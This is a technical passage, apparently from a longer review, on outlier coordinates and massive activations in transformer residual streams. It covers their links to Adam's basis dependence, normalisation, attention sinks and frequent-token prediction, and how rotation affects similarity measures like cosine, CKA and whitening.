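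The same reasoning applies to SOAP, which Singh didn't include. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci et al., 2024) describes SOAP as Adam run in the eigenbasis of Shampoo's matrices. If a rotation $R$ turns $G$ into $RG$, the eigenvectors $U$ become $RU$, and the gradient's coordinates along them are $(RU)^\top(RG) = U^\top G$, the same as before. The eigenvectors' order and signs are arbitrary, but they don't affect the update because Adam commutes with reorderings and sign flips. SOAP is therefore rotation-equivariant as long as the eigenvalues are distinct, even though it runs Adam internally.

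Singh tested the criterion on a different symmetry, inside attention heads. A head depends on its query and key matrices only through their product, so rotating both together leaves its function unchanged. Two transformers that differed only by such a rotation stayed indistinguishable under SGD but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56% in relative size. This confirms that Adam's dependence on the basis can change the function a transformer learns, but it doesn't show that the dependence produces outliers in the residual stream.

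### Training without Adam

That requires training transformers with different optimisers and measuring the residual stream, which Kaul and colleagues did with GPT-2-style models of 130 million parameters. Most runs used an RMSNorm with a single gain and replaced the usual attention softmax with softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator so that a head can attend to nothing.

| Optimiser and changes | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
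|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as many steps | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as many steps | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 27.3 | 323.0 |
| OrthoAdam, RMSNorm with separate gains | 26.7 | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam, LayerNorm | 26.6 | 188.4 |

RMSProp divides gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares but doesn't average the gradients, and it still produced large outliers. SGD with momentum averages the gradients without the division and produced almost none, so the division seems to matter much more than the averaging. Undertraining can't explain the low kurtosis under SGD with momentum, since that model reached a better perplexity than the Adam model, though it took eight times as many steps.

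Its kurtosis of 5.0 is unexpectedly high, though. Kaul and colleagues round the SGD results to about 3, but a random direction in 768 dimensions rarely has a kurtosis outside 2.5 to 3.5. SGD with momentum is exactly equivariant, so something else in that run must have slightly favoured the coordinates.

OrthoAdam, a variant of Adam, tests the role of the basis more directly. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, calculates Adam's step in the rotated basis, and rotates the step back. The update rule is still Adam's, but its axes no longer line up with the stored coordinates. With softmax-1 and a single gain, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis from 140 to 3 in the same number of steps as Adam, with perplexity only 0.2 higher.

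The bottom rows of the table are harder to explain. Separate gains for each coordinate make the model depend on its axes, so it makes sense that outliers return with them. But the ordinary softmax works on attention scores, which don't change when the stream rotates. If OrthoAdam had removed every preference for particular coordinates, restoring the ordinary softmax shouldn't have brought outliers back to them. Elhage and colleagues got a kurtosis of 3 from their rotated models without changing the softmax.

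One possible explanation is that OrthoAdam's rotations don't fully mix the coordinates. A dense orthogonal matrix for a single 768 × 768 weight matrix would have about 350 billion entries, which is too many to be practical. Maes and colleagues faced the same problem and combined smaller rotations with reorderings. Any such shortcut could leave some trace of the original coordinates.

The longer training runs show the same dependence on attention. In a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model with ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis on tokens after the first from 141.5 to 20.2. In a Llama-2-style model of the same size, it made almost no difference (170.0 without it, 169.5 with it). Adding softmax-1 to OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis to 7.3 in the GPT-2 model and 6.9 in the Llama-2-style model. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the combination reduced the kurtosis on these tokens from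 351.9 to 3.0 without worsening perplexity.

He and colleagues made a similar comparison with SOAP. Their version of kurtosis first takes each coordinate's root mean square $s_j$ over many tokens:

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

$K$ is 1 when all coordinates have the same typical size and $d$ when only one is non-zero, so its values aren't comparable with those of Kaul and colleagues. In a 125-million-parameter model with LayerNorm, replacing AdamW (Adam with weight decay) with SOAP reduced $K$ from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. This is good evidence that training can be fast without producing large outliers.

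He and colleagues also made Adam less adaptive by raising $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is large compared with $\sqrt{\hat v}$, Adam divides every weight's update by nearly the same number and behaves like SGD with momentum. Raising $\varepsilon$ reduced the outliers, as one would expect if dividing separately for each weight contributes to them. Lowering the learning rate also reduced them. The size of the effect varied a lot. In the LayerNorm model, a thousandfold increase in $\varepsilon$ reduced $K$ only from 61.4 to 43.6.

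### Muon in larger models

Muon matters here because it is equivariant and trains large models efficiently. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, used it to train a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. They combined Muon with a single-gain RMSNorm and an extra learned matrix after the embedding, and report an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for standard training. The models that their group, dmis-lab, released with the paper show how much each change contributes. All the models in the table have 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens.

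| Optimiser | Optimiser for embeddings | Single-gain norm | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | No | No | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | No | No | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Muon | No | No | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | No | Yes | 703.23 |
| Muon | Adam | Yes | No | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | Yes | Yes | 0.04 |

Training with Muon in the usual way, which uses Adam for the embeddings, barely reduced the outliers. A model described only as "trained with Muon" may therefore still have a privileged basis in its residual stream.

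The pattern fits the symmetry argument well. The embedding matrix writes directly to the stream, so training it with Adam ties the stream to its stored coordinates even if Muon trains every other matrix. Separate gains do the same. The projection puts another matrix between the embedding's coordinates and the stream's, much as the rotations of Elhage and colleagues did. The table lacks the most informative combination, which would use Muon for everything, including the embeddings, with a single-gain norm and no projection. The symmetry argument predicts an excess kurtosis near zero for that model as well.

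Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) report more mixed results in *Beyond Outliers*. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, using six optimisers for most sizes, and measured the ratio of the largest entry to the median entry in each activation vector. At 760 million parameters, Muon had the lowest ratio of the six. Shampoo, which is also equivariant, had the highest, above even AdamW.

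This result shows that choosing an optimiser with an equivariant formula does not reliably prevent outliers. It doesn't refute the symmetry argument, because a high ratio could come from any other part of the training setup that depends on the axes. The measurements also come from the end of the network, whereas He and colleagues found the most extreme outliers mostly in earlier layers.

Some researchers judge outliers indirectly, by how much accuracy a model loses when they compress it by storing its numbers in fewer bits. He et al. found that this drop in accuracy closely followed their kurtosis measure at 8 bits. Vlassis et al. found no such relation across optimisers at 4 bits. Their models with 1.5 billion parameters had equal loss before compression, but afterwards the Muon model scored 47.8% on standard tasks, the AdamW model 62.5% and the Shampoo model 63.9%. Vlassis et al. trace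 this to errors that grow as they pass through the layers, which an outlier count at one layer doesn't capture. A model may therefore keep its accuracy despite large outliers, or lose accuracy without them.

The evidence from fine-tuning is no longer valid. Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) originally reported in *Advancing Model Refinement* that, on six of eight benchmarks, models fine-tuned with Muon lost less accuracy under 4-bit compression than models fine-tuned with Adam. According to a correction notice, the training software had silently replaced both optimisers with AdamW, so the results are not evidence about Muon.

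### Why Adam is only part of the explanation

Changing the architecture can also shrink outliers dramatically, even with Adam. He et al. designed a transformer block without normalisation layers, which instead scales down what each layer adds to the residual stream and limits attention scores by other means. They used AdamW to train a model built from these blocks and a standard model, both with 7 billion parameters. The standard model's $K$ rose above 600, while the new model's stayed below 10 at a similar loss. He et al. conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation layers and optimisers like Adam.

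An identity in their paper helps to explain how the two could interact. Let the rows of $X$ be the activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of $n$ tokens, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2 d\,K + \sum_{i \neq j} (X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} (x_\alpha \cdot x_\beta)^2$$

The right-hand side depends only on dot products between token vectors, so a rotation can't change it. It is large when the vectors for different tokens are similar. The left-hand side has one part that measures outlier coordinates and another that measures correlations between coordinates, and a rotation can increase one while decreasing the other.

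Suppose all tokens have the same vector. If the vector lies on one coordinate, $K = d$ and the correlations are zero. If it is spread evenly over all coordinates, $K = 1$ and the correlations account for the rest. So why different tokens share a large common component seems to be a separate question from why that component lies on a few coordinates. The architecture clearly affects the common component, and the optimiser helps determine whether it lines up with the axes. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained with Adam, the layer where $K$ exceeded 1,000 was also the one where tokens were most alike, with an average correlation between them above 0.8.

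This also means that a kurtosis of 3 doesn't show that a dominant direction has gone away. Kaul and colleagues report that in their model with 350 million parameters, the largest activation on tokens after the first averaged 3,801 with standard training and 333 with OrthoAdam and softmax-1. Spreading the same activation across more coordinates could explain the whole reduction, because randomly rotating a vector of length 3,801 in 1,024 dimensions gives entries with a typical size of about 119 and a largest size of around 400. At 1.4 billion parameters, the activations themselves must have become smaller, because the largest fell from 7,051 to 132 and spreading alone would have left it at over 500.

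The least understood part is how Adam's dependence on the axes produces outliers. Kaul et al. observe that the largest weights in their models act on the outlier coordinates, and infer that Adam must give these weights unusually large updates. But Adam's rule evens out the step sizes of different weights. If every coordinate of a vector can move by at most $\eta$ in one step, the vector can move $\eta\sqrt{d}$ along the diagonal (1, 1, …, 1) but only $\eta$ along a single axis. Based on speed alone, one would expect Adam to favour directions spread over all the coordinates rather than outliers. He et al. break the growth of $K$ into terms with different powers of the learning rate and find that most of it comes from the higher-order terms. That fits with the effect of lowering the learning rate, but it doesn't explain why a few coordinates grow much more than the rest.

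## What the outlier coordinates do in the model

Training partly explains why extreme values end up on single coordinates, but not what the model does with them. The word "outlier" covers three patterns that occur in different places and probably do different things.

Massive activations appear on a few tokens, usually the first token of a text or delimiters such as full stops and line breaks, and mostly in the middle layers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) quotes the definition from the 2024 paper that named them, which counts a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median size in its layer. These values typically occur in four or fewer of a model's coordinates.

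Persistent outliers are coordinates with a large, often nearly constant value on a large share of tokens. Many of the outliers that Dettmers and colleagues counted must be persistent, because they found an average of 12 outlier values per token in each outlier coordinate over all layers, too many to come from a few tokens.

Last-layer outliers are coordinates that take extreme values for most inputs just before the model predicts the next token. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found that most of these coordinates are not outliers in earlier layers. They also looked for massive activations in the last layer and found none.

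### How a model writes and erases massive activations

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations through seven Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the extreme values to the residual stream, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. They count each attention layer and each MLP as a separate block, so Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks. Its fourth block, an MLP, writes the massive activations, and its 62nd removes them. The blocks in between change these coordinates by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the values persist in the residual stream.

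An MLP in these models computes

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\,h)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the normalised stream, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ read from it, and $W_{\text{down}}$ writes the result back. $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to 0 for large negative $z$. Where it is close to $z$, the layer multiplies two linear functions of $h$, so output coordinate $k$ is approximately the quadratic form $h^\top S_k\,h$, where $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights.

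For the outlier coordinates of Llama 2 7B, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $S_k$ is far larger than the others. The corresponding unit eigenvector $s$ is nearly the same for all of these coordinates. The output is therefore approximately

$$F_k(h) \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and the trigger direction $s$, and the factor $d$ appears because normalisation gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$. For a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. For an input that points exactly along $s$ it is $d\lambda_k$, which is 4,096 times as large in Llama 2 7B. This is why only tokens close to the trigger direction get massive activations.

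The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map turns it towards $s$. When Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item at the start of a text, more than 98% of the items developed massive activations in every model. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. Delimiters attend mostly to themselves in early layers, which has a similar effect.

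Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this derivation. They compared SiLU's input and output on first tokens. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine between the two would be 1. It was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the assumption held approximately in just one of six models. They assume instead that a single coordinate $i$ of $h$ has a large value $x$. SiLU then keeps the neurons with a positive gate and switches off the rest, which gives

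$$F(h) \approx x^2 \sum_{j:\,G_{ji}>0} G_{ji}\,U_{ji}\,w_j$$

where $G_{ji}$ and $U_{ji}$ are the entries of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that connect coordinate $i$ to hidden neuron $j$, and $w_j$ is the column of $W_{\text{down}}$ through which that neuron writes. The output still grows with the square of the input. In Llama 3.2 1B, one neuron accounts for almost the entire sum, and its column already has the shape of the massive activation.

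Coordinate 894 triggers the massive activations in that model. In one example it had a value of 8.8 on the first token, while every other coordinate was below 2 in size. Mao and colleagues also fed random vectors into the MLP. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest entry to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to either of two other coordinates.

So the trigger, like the output, seems to lie close to an axis. RMSNorm's separate gain for each coordinate may contribute to this. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in the layer of Qwen3-4B where massive activations emerge, the first token's normalised vector is unusually concentrated on the coordinates with the largest gains.

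### One direction with few non-zero entries

The outlier coordinates share a trigger, so they rise together, and the ratio between coordinates $a$ and $b$ is $\lambda_a/\lambda_b$ whichever token sets them off. The MLP therefore adds $c\,u$ to the stream, where the direction $u$ is fixed and the strength $c$ depends on the token. Measurements support a fixed direction. Sun and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between different tokens with massive activations is close to 1 once the early block has written to them. Shi and colleagues found that the direction also barely changes across inputs and middle layers.

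Three outlier coordinates are thus better understood as one direction with three large entries. Suppose these entries are 2,000, 1,000 and 500 in a stream with 4,096 coordinates. By the rotation argument, a rotated copy of the model computes the same function. Its MLP writes $c\,Ru$, which has the same length as before, about 2,290, but is spread over all the coordinates. The entries have a typical size of 36, and the largest is only five or six times the median. By the definition above, the rotated copy has no massive activations, although it uses the same vector for the same purpose.

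An explanation of what massive activations do applies equally to the rotated copy if it depends on the length or direction of $c\,u$. But an explanation that requires $u$ to have few non-zero entries can't be right about the function the model computes.

### Attention sinks

Massive activations usually occur on attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention from many heads regardless of their meaning. The softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head must attend to something even when no token has useful information for it. The first token can serve as a sink because every later token can attend to it.

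Sun and colleagues explain how massive activations help. Normalisation divides the stream by its length, which $c\,u$ dominates, leaving approximately $u$ scaled to a fixed length. The first token therefore has nearly the same key in every prompt, and a head can learn queries that match it. Sun and colleagues say that the normalised vector has to be nearly constant and sparse. But the rotation argument shows that sparsity can't be necessary, because the rotated copy has a dense vector with exactly the same keys. The keys occupy very few dimensions because the outlier coordinates keep fixed ratios.

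Mao and colleagues tested the link in Llama 3.2 1B by overwriting coordinate 894 of the first token just before the MLP that writes the massive activations. When they set it to −7.5 or lower, the massive activations disappeared and the first token's average share of attention in the next layer fell from 89% to about 46%. Not all of the remaining 46% is due to a sink, since the first token in a ten-token sentence would get 29% even if every token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. But the share stayed near 89% for all values above about −2.5, including values that are normal for other tokens. Changing the coordinate can therefore weaken the sink, but something else in the first token's activation must also help to sustain it.

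Training can also produce one of the two phenomena without the other. Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models, mostly on 100 billion tokens each, and changed one thing at a time. The table gives the share of attention heads with a sink, meaning that some early position receives over 30% of the head's attention on average.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
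|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on attention, computed from the current activation | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The second and third rows have many sinks but only small activations, and their perplexity is no worse. So transformers don't need massive activations to have sinks, even if a model that developed them during training relies on them. The gate removes nearly all sinks, which fits the idea that heads use a sink to do nothing when they have no better way to switch off.

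### Competing accounts of their purpose

Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as implicit parameters. The vector at the first token is nearly the same in every prompt, so later layers can use it as a constant, like a learned bias. Models with explicit learned biases in their attention layers don't develop massive activations. McClendon and colleagues cite this result, from the 2024 paper that named massive activations, as evidence that they serve this role.

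Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look at training instead. Normalisation removes most of the forward effect of a large activation, but size still matters when gradients flow back. A head's output for token $t$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, with weight $a_{ts}$ on token $s$. The gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ at the value vector $v_s$ is therefore

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\,g_t$$

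where $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$. If 1,000 later tokens each give half their attention to the first one, it collects 1,000 gradients at half strength. Chen and colleagues found that the gradient on the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 positions.

A large activation can protect earlier layers from this. If $g$ is the gradient at the output of RMSNorm and $\gamma$ holds its gains, the gradient at its input $x$ satisfies

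$$\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\| \le \frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\text{rms}(x)}\,\|g\|$$

so doubling the size of $x$ halves the bound. Once the gains are equal, this argument depends only on the length of the vector. It could explain why the first token's vector is long, but not why it lies along a few axes, for which Adam is still the best explanation.

To test their account, Chen and colleagues trained models that shrink the gradients passing through short value vectors, which sink tokens usually have. One version also shrank the value vectors, while a control version changed only the gradients. Both kept their attention sinks but had much smaller massive activations. The control is the stronger evidence because it shows that changing gradients is enough to suppress massive activations. However, they ran it only at 0.3 billion parameters and don't rule out other influences, such as the optimiser.

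In the last row of their table, Sun and colleagues measured fewer sinks, yet the largest activation grew tenfold. This seems to contradict this account, since fewer sinks should mean less gradient to suppress. But they measured sinks on texts of 64 tokens, and this model had received no training loss on such early positions, so it may well have had sinks further along.

The two accounts are compatible. A large constant vector could arise because it stabilises training and then serve later layers as a bias, or it could arise because later layers use it as a bias and then stabilise training.

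### How they develop during training

McClendon and colleagues studied training runs of their own models, the main one with 51 million parameters, and public checkpoints of the Pythia research models. They found that chance decides which coordinates carry the massive activations. The top three in Pythia-410m were 357, 130 and 966 in the standard run; 110, 345 and 27 with a second random seed; and 424, 584 and 216 with a third. The symmetry of Adam predicts this variation. In the standard run, the final top three were in place by step 4,000 of 143,000.

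After that, the other large coordinates slowly faded. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the top three coordinates' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, limits the growth. In the 51-million-parameter model, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient roughly halves the peak. Without decay, the activation did not peak within the run. Sun and colleagues' much larger model also had far bigger activations when trained without weight decay.

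These measurements help explain how Adam could produce outliers even though its rule evens out step sizes. In Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues compared weight decay with the gradient's push on the weights that write to the large coordinates. Measured as a relative growth rate, the raw push was about 0.0001, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01, so the weights should have shrunk. But Adam rescales each gradient, which amplifies a weak but persistent push. After rescaling, the push on the large coordinates exceeded the decay, while the push on randomly chosen coordinates stayed near zero. Adam therefore keeps large coordinates large, but why some of them survive and others collapse remains unexplained, because the push is similar for both groups.

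The surviving coordinates are also partly redundant. At step 16,000, removing any one of the top three lowered the share of attention going to the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08. Experiments that delete one outlier at a time can therefore underestimate the group's combined effect.

### Last-layer outliers and frequent words

Macocco and colleagues had eight models predict the next token for 50,000 passages of 100 words. They counted a last-layer coordinate as an outlier if its median value over the passages was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Then they set all the outliers in each model to zero.

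| Model | Outliers | Accuracy | Accuracy without outliers | Distinct tokens predicted | Distinct tokens without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| llama-8b | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
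| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Removing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. That comparison exaggerates how special the outliers are, because deleting 36 huge values changes the vector far more than deleting 36 ordinary ones. McClendon and colleagues had the same problem with massive activations, which seemed to have their own regulation mechanism until they were compared with equally large controls.

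The models' predictions are better evidence. Without the outliers, most models predicted a wider range of tokens. With only the outliers left, pythia-12b predicted 195 different tokens across 50,000 passages, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of them.

The score for a token is the dot product of the last-layer activation with that token's row in the output head, so we can compute the outliers' contribution separately. When pythia-12b predicts "the", its 36 outliers add about as much to that token's score as the other 5,084 coordinates do. When it predicts "States" instead, the outliers still add a similar amount to the score of "the", but the other coordinates outweigh them. The outliers therefore act like a constant bonus for common words, which is a sensible starting point for guessing the next word in English.

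At training step 500, Pythia-12b had only one outlier coordinate but already overpredicted words such as "the" and "of". Outliers appeared in larger numbers around steps 3,000 to 4,000 and seem to have become responsible for this overprediction.

This account fits five of the eight models. In opt-13b and gemma-9b, the outliers' contributions to the scores of common words nearly cancel out. In stable-12b, removing the outliers made the predictions less varied, and the outliers' function there is unknown.

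### Are outliers noise?

The evidence on persistent outliers in the hidden layers is more limited, and much of it concerns BERT, an older type of model that fills in missing words. Macocco and colleagues cite *BERT Busters* as one of several studies that link removing a few outlier coordinates to worse general performance. They also describe a 2022 study by Puccetti and colleagues, in which these coordinates tended to be larger on more frequent input words. Removing the coordinates seemed to make BERT predict frequent words more often, the opposite of what Macocco and colleagues found. The two studies used different types of model and defined outliers differently, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

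Deleting the outlier coordinates from a trained model affects how well it works, but this doesn't show that they carry much information about a particular text. Most of these experiments set coordinates to zero, which removes both a coordinate's constant value and its variation from token to token. Replacing each value with the coordinate's average would remove only the variation. If the model then worked as well as before, that would suggest it relies on the constant value rather than the variation.

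For massive activations and many last-layer outliers, most of the effect on the model probably comes from the constant part of their values. This constant can shift every prediction, but it can also mislead someone who compares activations, because they all share it. If the same three coordinates hold 99% of the squared length of each of two activations, in the same ratios and with the same signs, the cosine between the two is at least 0.98, even if their remaining coordinates are opposite.

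## Invariant measures and isotropic data are different assumptions

Two activations that share three dominant coordinates have a cosine near 1. Applying the same rotation to both vectors leaves their cosine unchanged, so the alignment of outliers with the stored axes doesn't affect it.

Reading a cosine of 0.3 as evidence that two directions are related assumes that the measure gives the same answer in every rotated basis, which the cosine always does. It also assumes that the activations are isotropic, or spread evenly over all directions, so that unrelated ones are nearly perpendicular. The activations of trained models are often not isotropic, and rotating them into a basis where no coordinate stands out would not make them any more so.

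The second assumption fails if all activations share a large mean, or if they vary more in some directions than in others. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, whose diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate. For two independent activations $x$ and $y$, the expected dot product is $\|\mu\|^2$. The expected squared length of each is $\|\mu\|^2 + \text{tr}\,\Sigma$, where the trace $\text{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the total variance. If lengths don't vary much, the average cosine is therefore

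$$\overline{\cos}(x, y) \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \text{tr}\,\Sigma}$$

A rotation $R$ turns the mean $\mu$ into $R\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ into $R\,\Sigma R^\top$. It preserves the length of the mean and the eigenvalues of the covariance, which are the variances along its principal directions. So in every basis, a shared mean raises the average cosine, and uneven variance makes cosines scatter more widely around their average.

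### One large coordinate, before and after a rotation

Suppose a stream has 4,096 coordinates. One coordinate equals 100 on every token, and the others are independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The vectors for two different tokens share only the constant. Their dot product is about 10,000 and each has a squared length of about 14,095, so their cosine is about 0.71. The kurtosis across each vector's coordinates is about 2,060.

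Rotating all the activations by the same random matrix leaves the cosine at 0.71 but lowers the kurtosis to about 3. The rotation spreads the constant 100 over all the coordinates, adding a fixed amount with a typical size of 1.56 to each. The largest entry in a vector is now about 7, as expected for 4,096 draws from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.86. Inspecting these coordinates one by one would not reveal a problem.

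Deleting the largest coordinate removes all of the shared part in the original version, leaving only noise, but has almost no effect in the rotated version. There, even deleting the 2,048 coordinates with the largest means would only lower the cosine to about 0.26. Subtracting the mean vector works in both versions because it removes the shared part regardless of which coordinates it lies in.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose each token has its own large coordinate, chosen at random, with a value of 100 or −100. Every vector again has a kurtosis of about 2,060, but the mean is zero and the variance is the same in all directions. Unrelated tokens rarely share their large coordinate, so their cosines are usually close to zero.

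| Activations | Kurtosis | Average cosine of unrelated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The same coordinate is 100 on every token | 2,060 | 0.71 |
| The same activations after a random rotation | 3 | 0.71 |
| A random coordinate is 100 or −100 on each token | 2,060 | 0 |
| Only noise | 3 | 0 |

Kurtosis therefore can't tell us whether cosines are misleading. It measures alignment with the axes, and the average cosine measures a shared direction.

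The example is extreme, but trained models can also have high excess kurtosis. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports a value of 81 for a model with 160 million parameters, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained with Adam reached about 1,819.

### Which procedures depend on the coordinates

A measure $m$ that returns a number is rotation-invariant if $m(Rx, Ry) = m(x, y)$ for every rotation $R$. A procedure $P$ that returns vectors is rotation-equivariant if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way, meaning $P(Rx) = R\,P(x)$. Here $P$ recomputes any means or variances it needs from the rotated data.

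| Procedure | Effect of rotating the data first |
|---|---|
| Cosine | Same number |
| Linear CKA | Same number |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Same variances, rotated directions |
| Centring | Rotated output |
| Symmetric (ZCA) whitening | Rotated output |
| Kurtosis across coordinates | Different number |
| Rank correlation across coordinates | Different number |
| Deleting coordinates | Different output |
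| Standardising | Different output |

Centring, standardising and whitening are easy to confuse. Their formulas are

$$x - \mu \qquad\qquad \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} \qquad\qquad \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

Centring subtracts the mean vector. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which equalises the variances along the stored axes but does not remove correlations between coordinates. Whitening multiplies by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, the symmetric positive-definite matrix whose square is $\Sigma^{-1}$. This removes the correlations too, so the result has equal variance in every direction.

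Centring is equivariant because $Rx - R\mu = R(x - \mu)$. For whitening, we need the inverse square root of the rotated covariance $R\,\Sigma R^\top$. It is $R\,\Sigma^{-1/2}R^\top$, because this matrix is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, and squaring it gives $R\,\Sigma^{-1}R^\top$. Whitening the rotated data therefore gives

$$R\,\Sigma^{-1/2}R^\top(Rx - R\mu) = R\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

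which is the original output, rotated. PCA whitening, another common version, expresses the same result in principal components. It differs from ZCA whitening only by a rotation, so both give the same cosines.

Standardising is not equivariant, as a counterexample shows. Suppose two independent coordinates have mean 0 and variances 9 and 1. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. Standardising turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If we first rotate the data with the matrix $R$ from the two-coordinate example in the first section, the vectors become (2.83, 1.41) and (1.41, 2.83), and both coordinates have a variance of 5. Standardising then divides both coordinates by 2.24, so the cosine stays at 0.8. The rotation has turned the uneven variance into a correlation between the coordinates, which standardising does not remove. Whitening gives a cosine of 0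 in either basis.

Rank correlation sorts the entries of each vector by size and compares the two orders. It is robust to a dominant direction only if that direction lies on a few axes. In the 4,096-coordinate example, the rank correlation between two unrelated tokens is close to 0 before the rotation, because an entry of 100 counts only as the largest, no matter how large it is. After the rotation, it is about 0.69, because every coordinate now contains a piece of the shared constant.

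Invariance, for its part, offers no protection against uneven variance. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares two sets of activations for the same tokens, often from different models. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred activations, it is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Rotating the activations in $X$ multiplies $X^\top Y$ by a rotation, which leaves this norm unchanged. The two models can even have different rotations, which is useful because their bases have no reason to match. But suppose that two models with 4,096 coordinates have only one component in common. It carries 10% of the variance in each model, and the remaining variance is spread evenly over the other directions. With enough tokens, their linear CKA is 0.98. The norms square the variances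 before adding them up, so one component with 10% of the variance outweighs 4,095 components that share the other 90%.

### The isotropic null and its correction

Researchers judge whether a cosine is surprisingly large by comparing it with the cosines expected between unrelated vectors. The simplest reference is the isotropic null, which assumes that at least one of the two vectors points in a uniformly random direction.

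Rotating both vectors leaves the cosine between them unchanged, so we can rotate them until one lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first entry $u_1$ of the other, a random unit vector $u$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean is 0. The squares of the $d$ entries add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same mean, so the mean of $u_1^2$ is $1/d$. The standard deviation of the cosine is exactly $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.016 for 4,096 coordinates.

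If the variance is uneven, we need a different calculation. Take two independent activations from centred data with covariance $\Sigma$. The mean square of their dot product is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x \cdot y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[x^\top \Sigma\, x\big] = \text{tr}(\Sigma^2) = \sum_i \lambda_i^2$$

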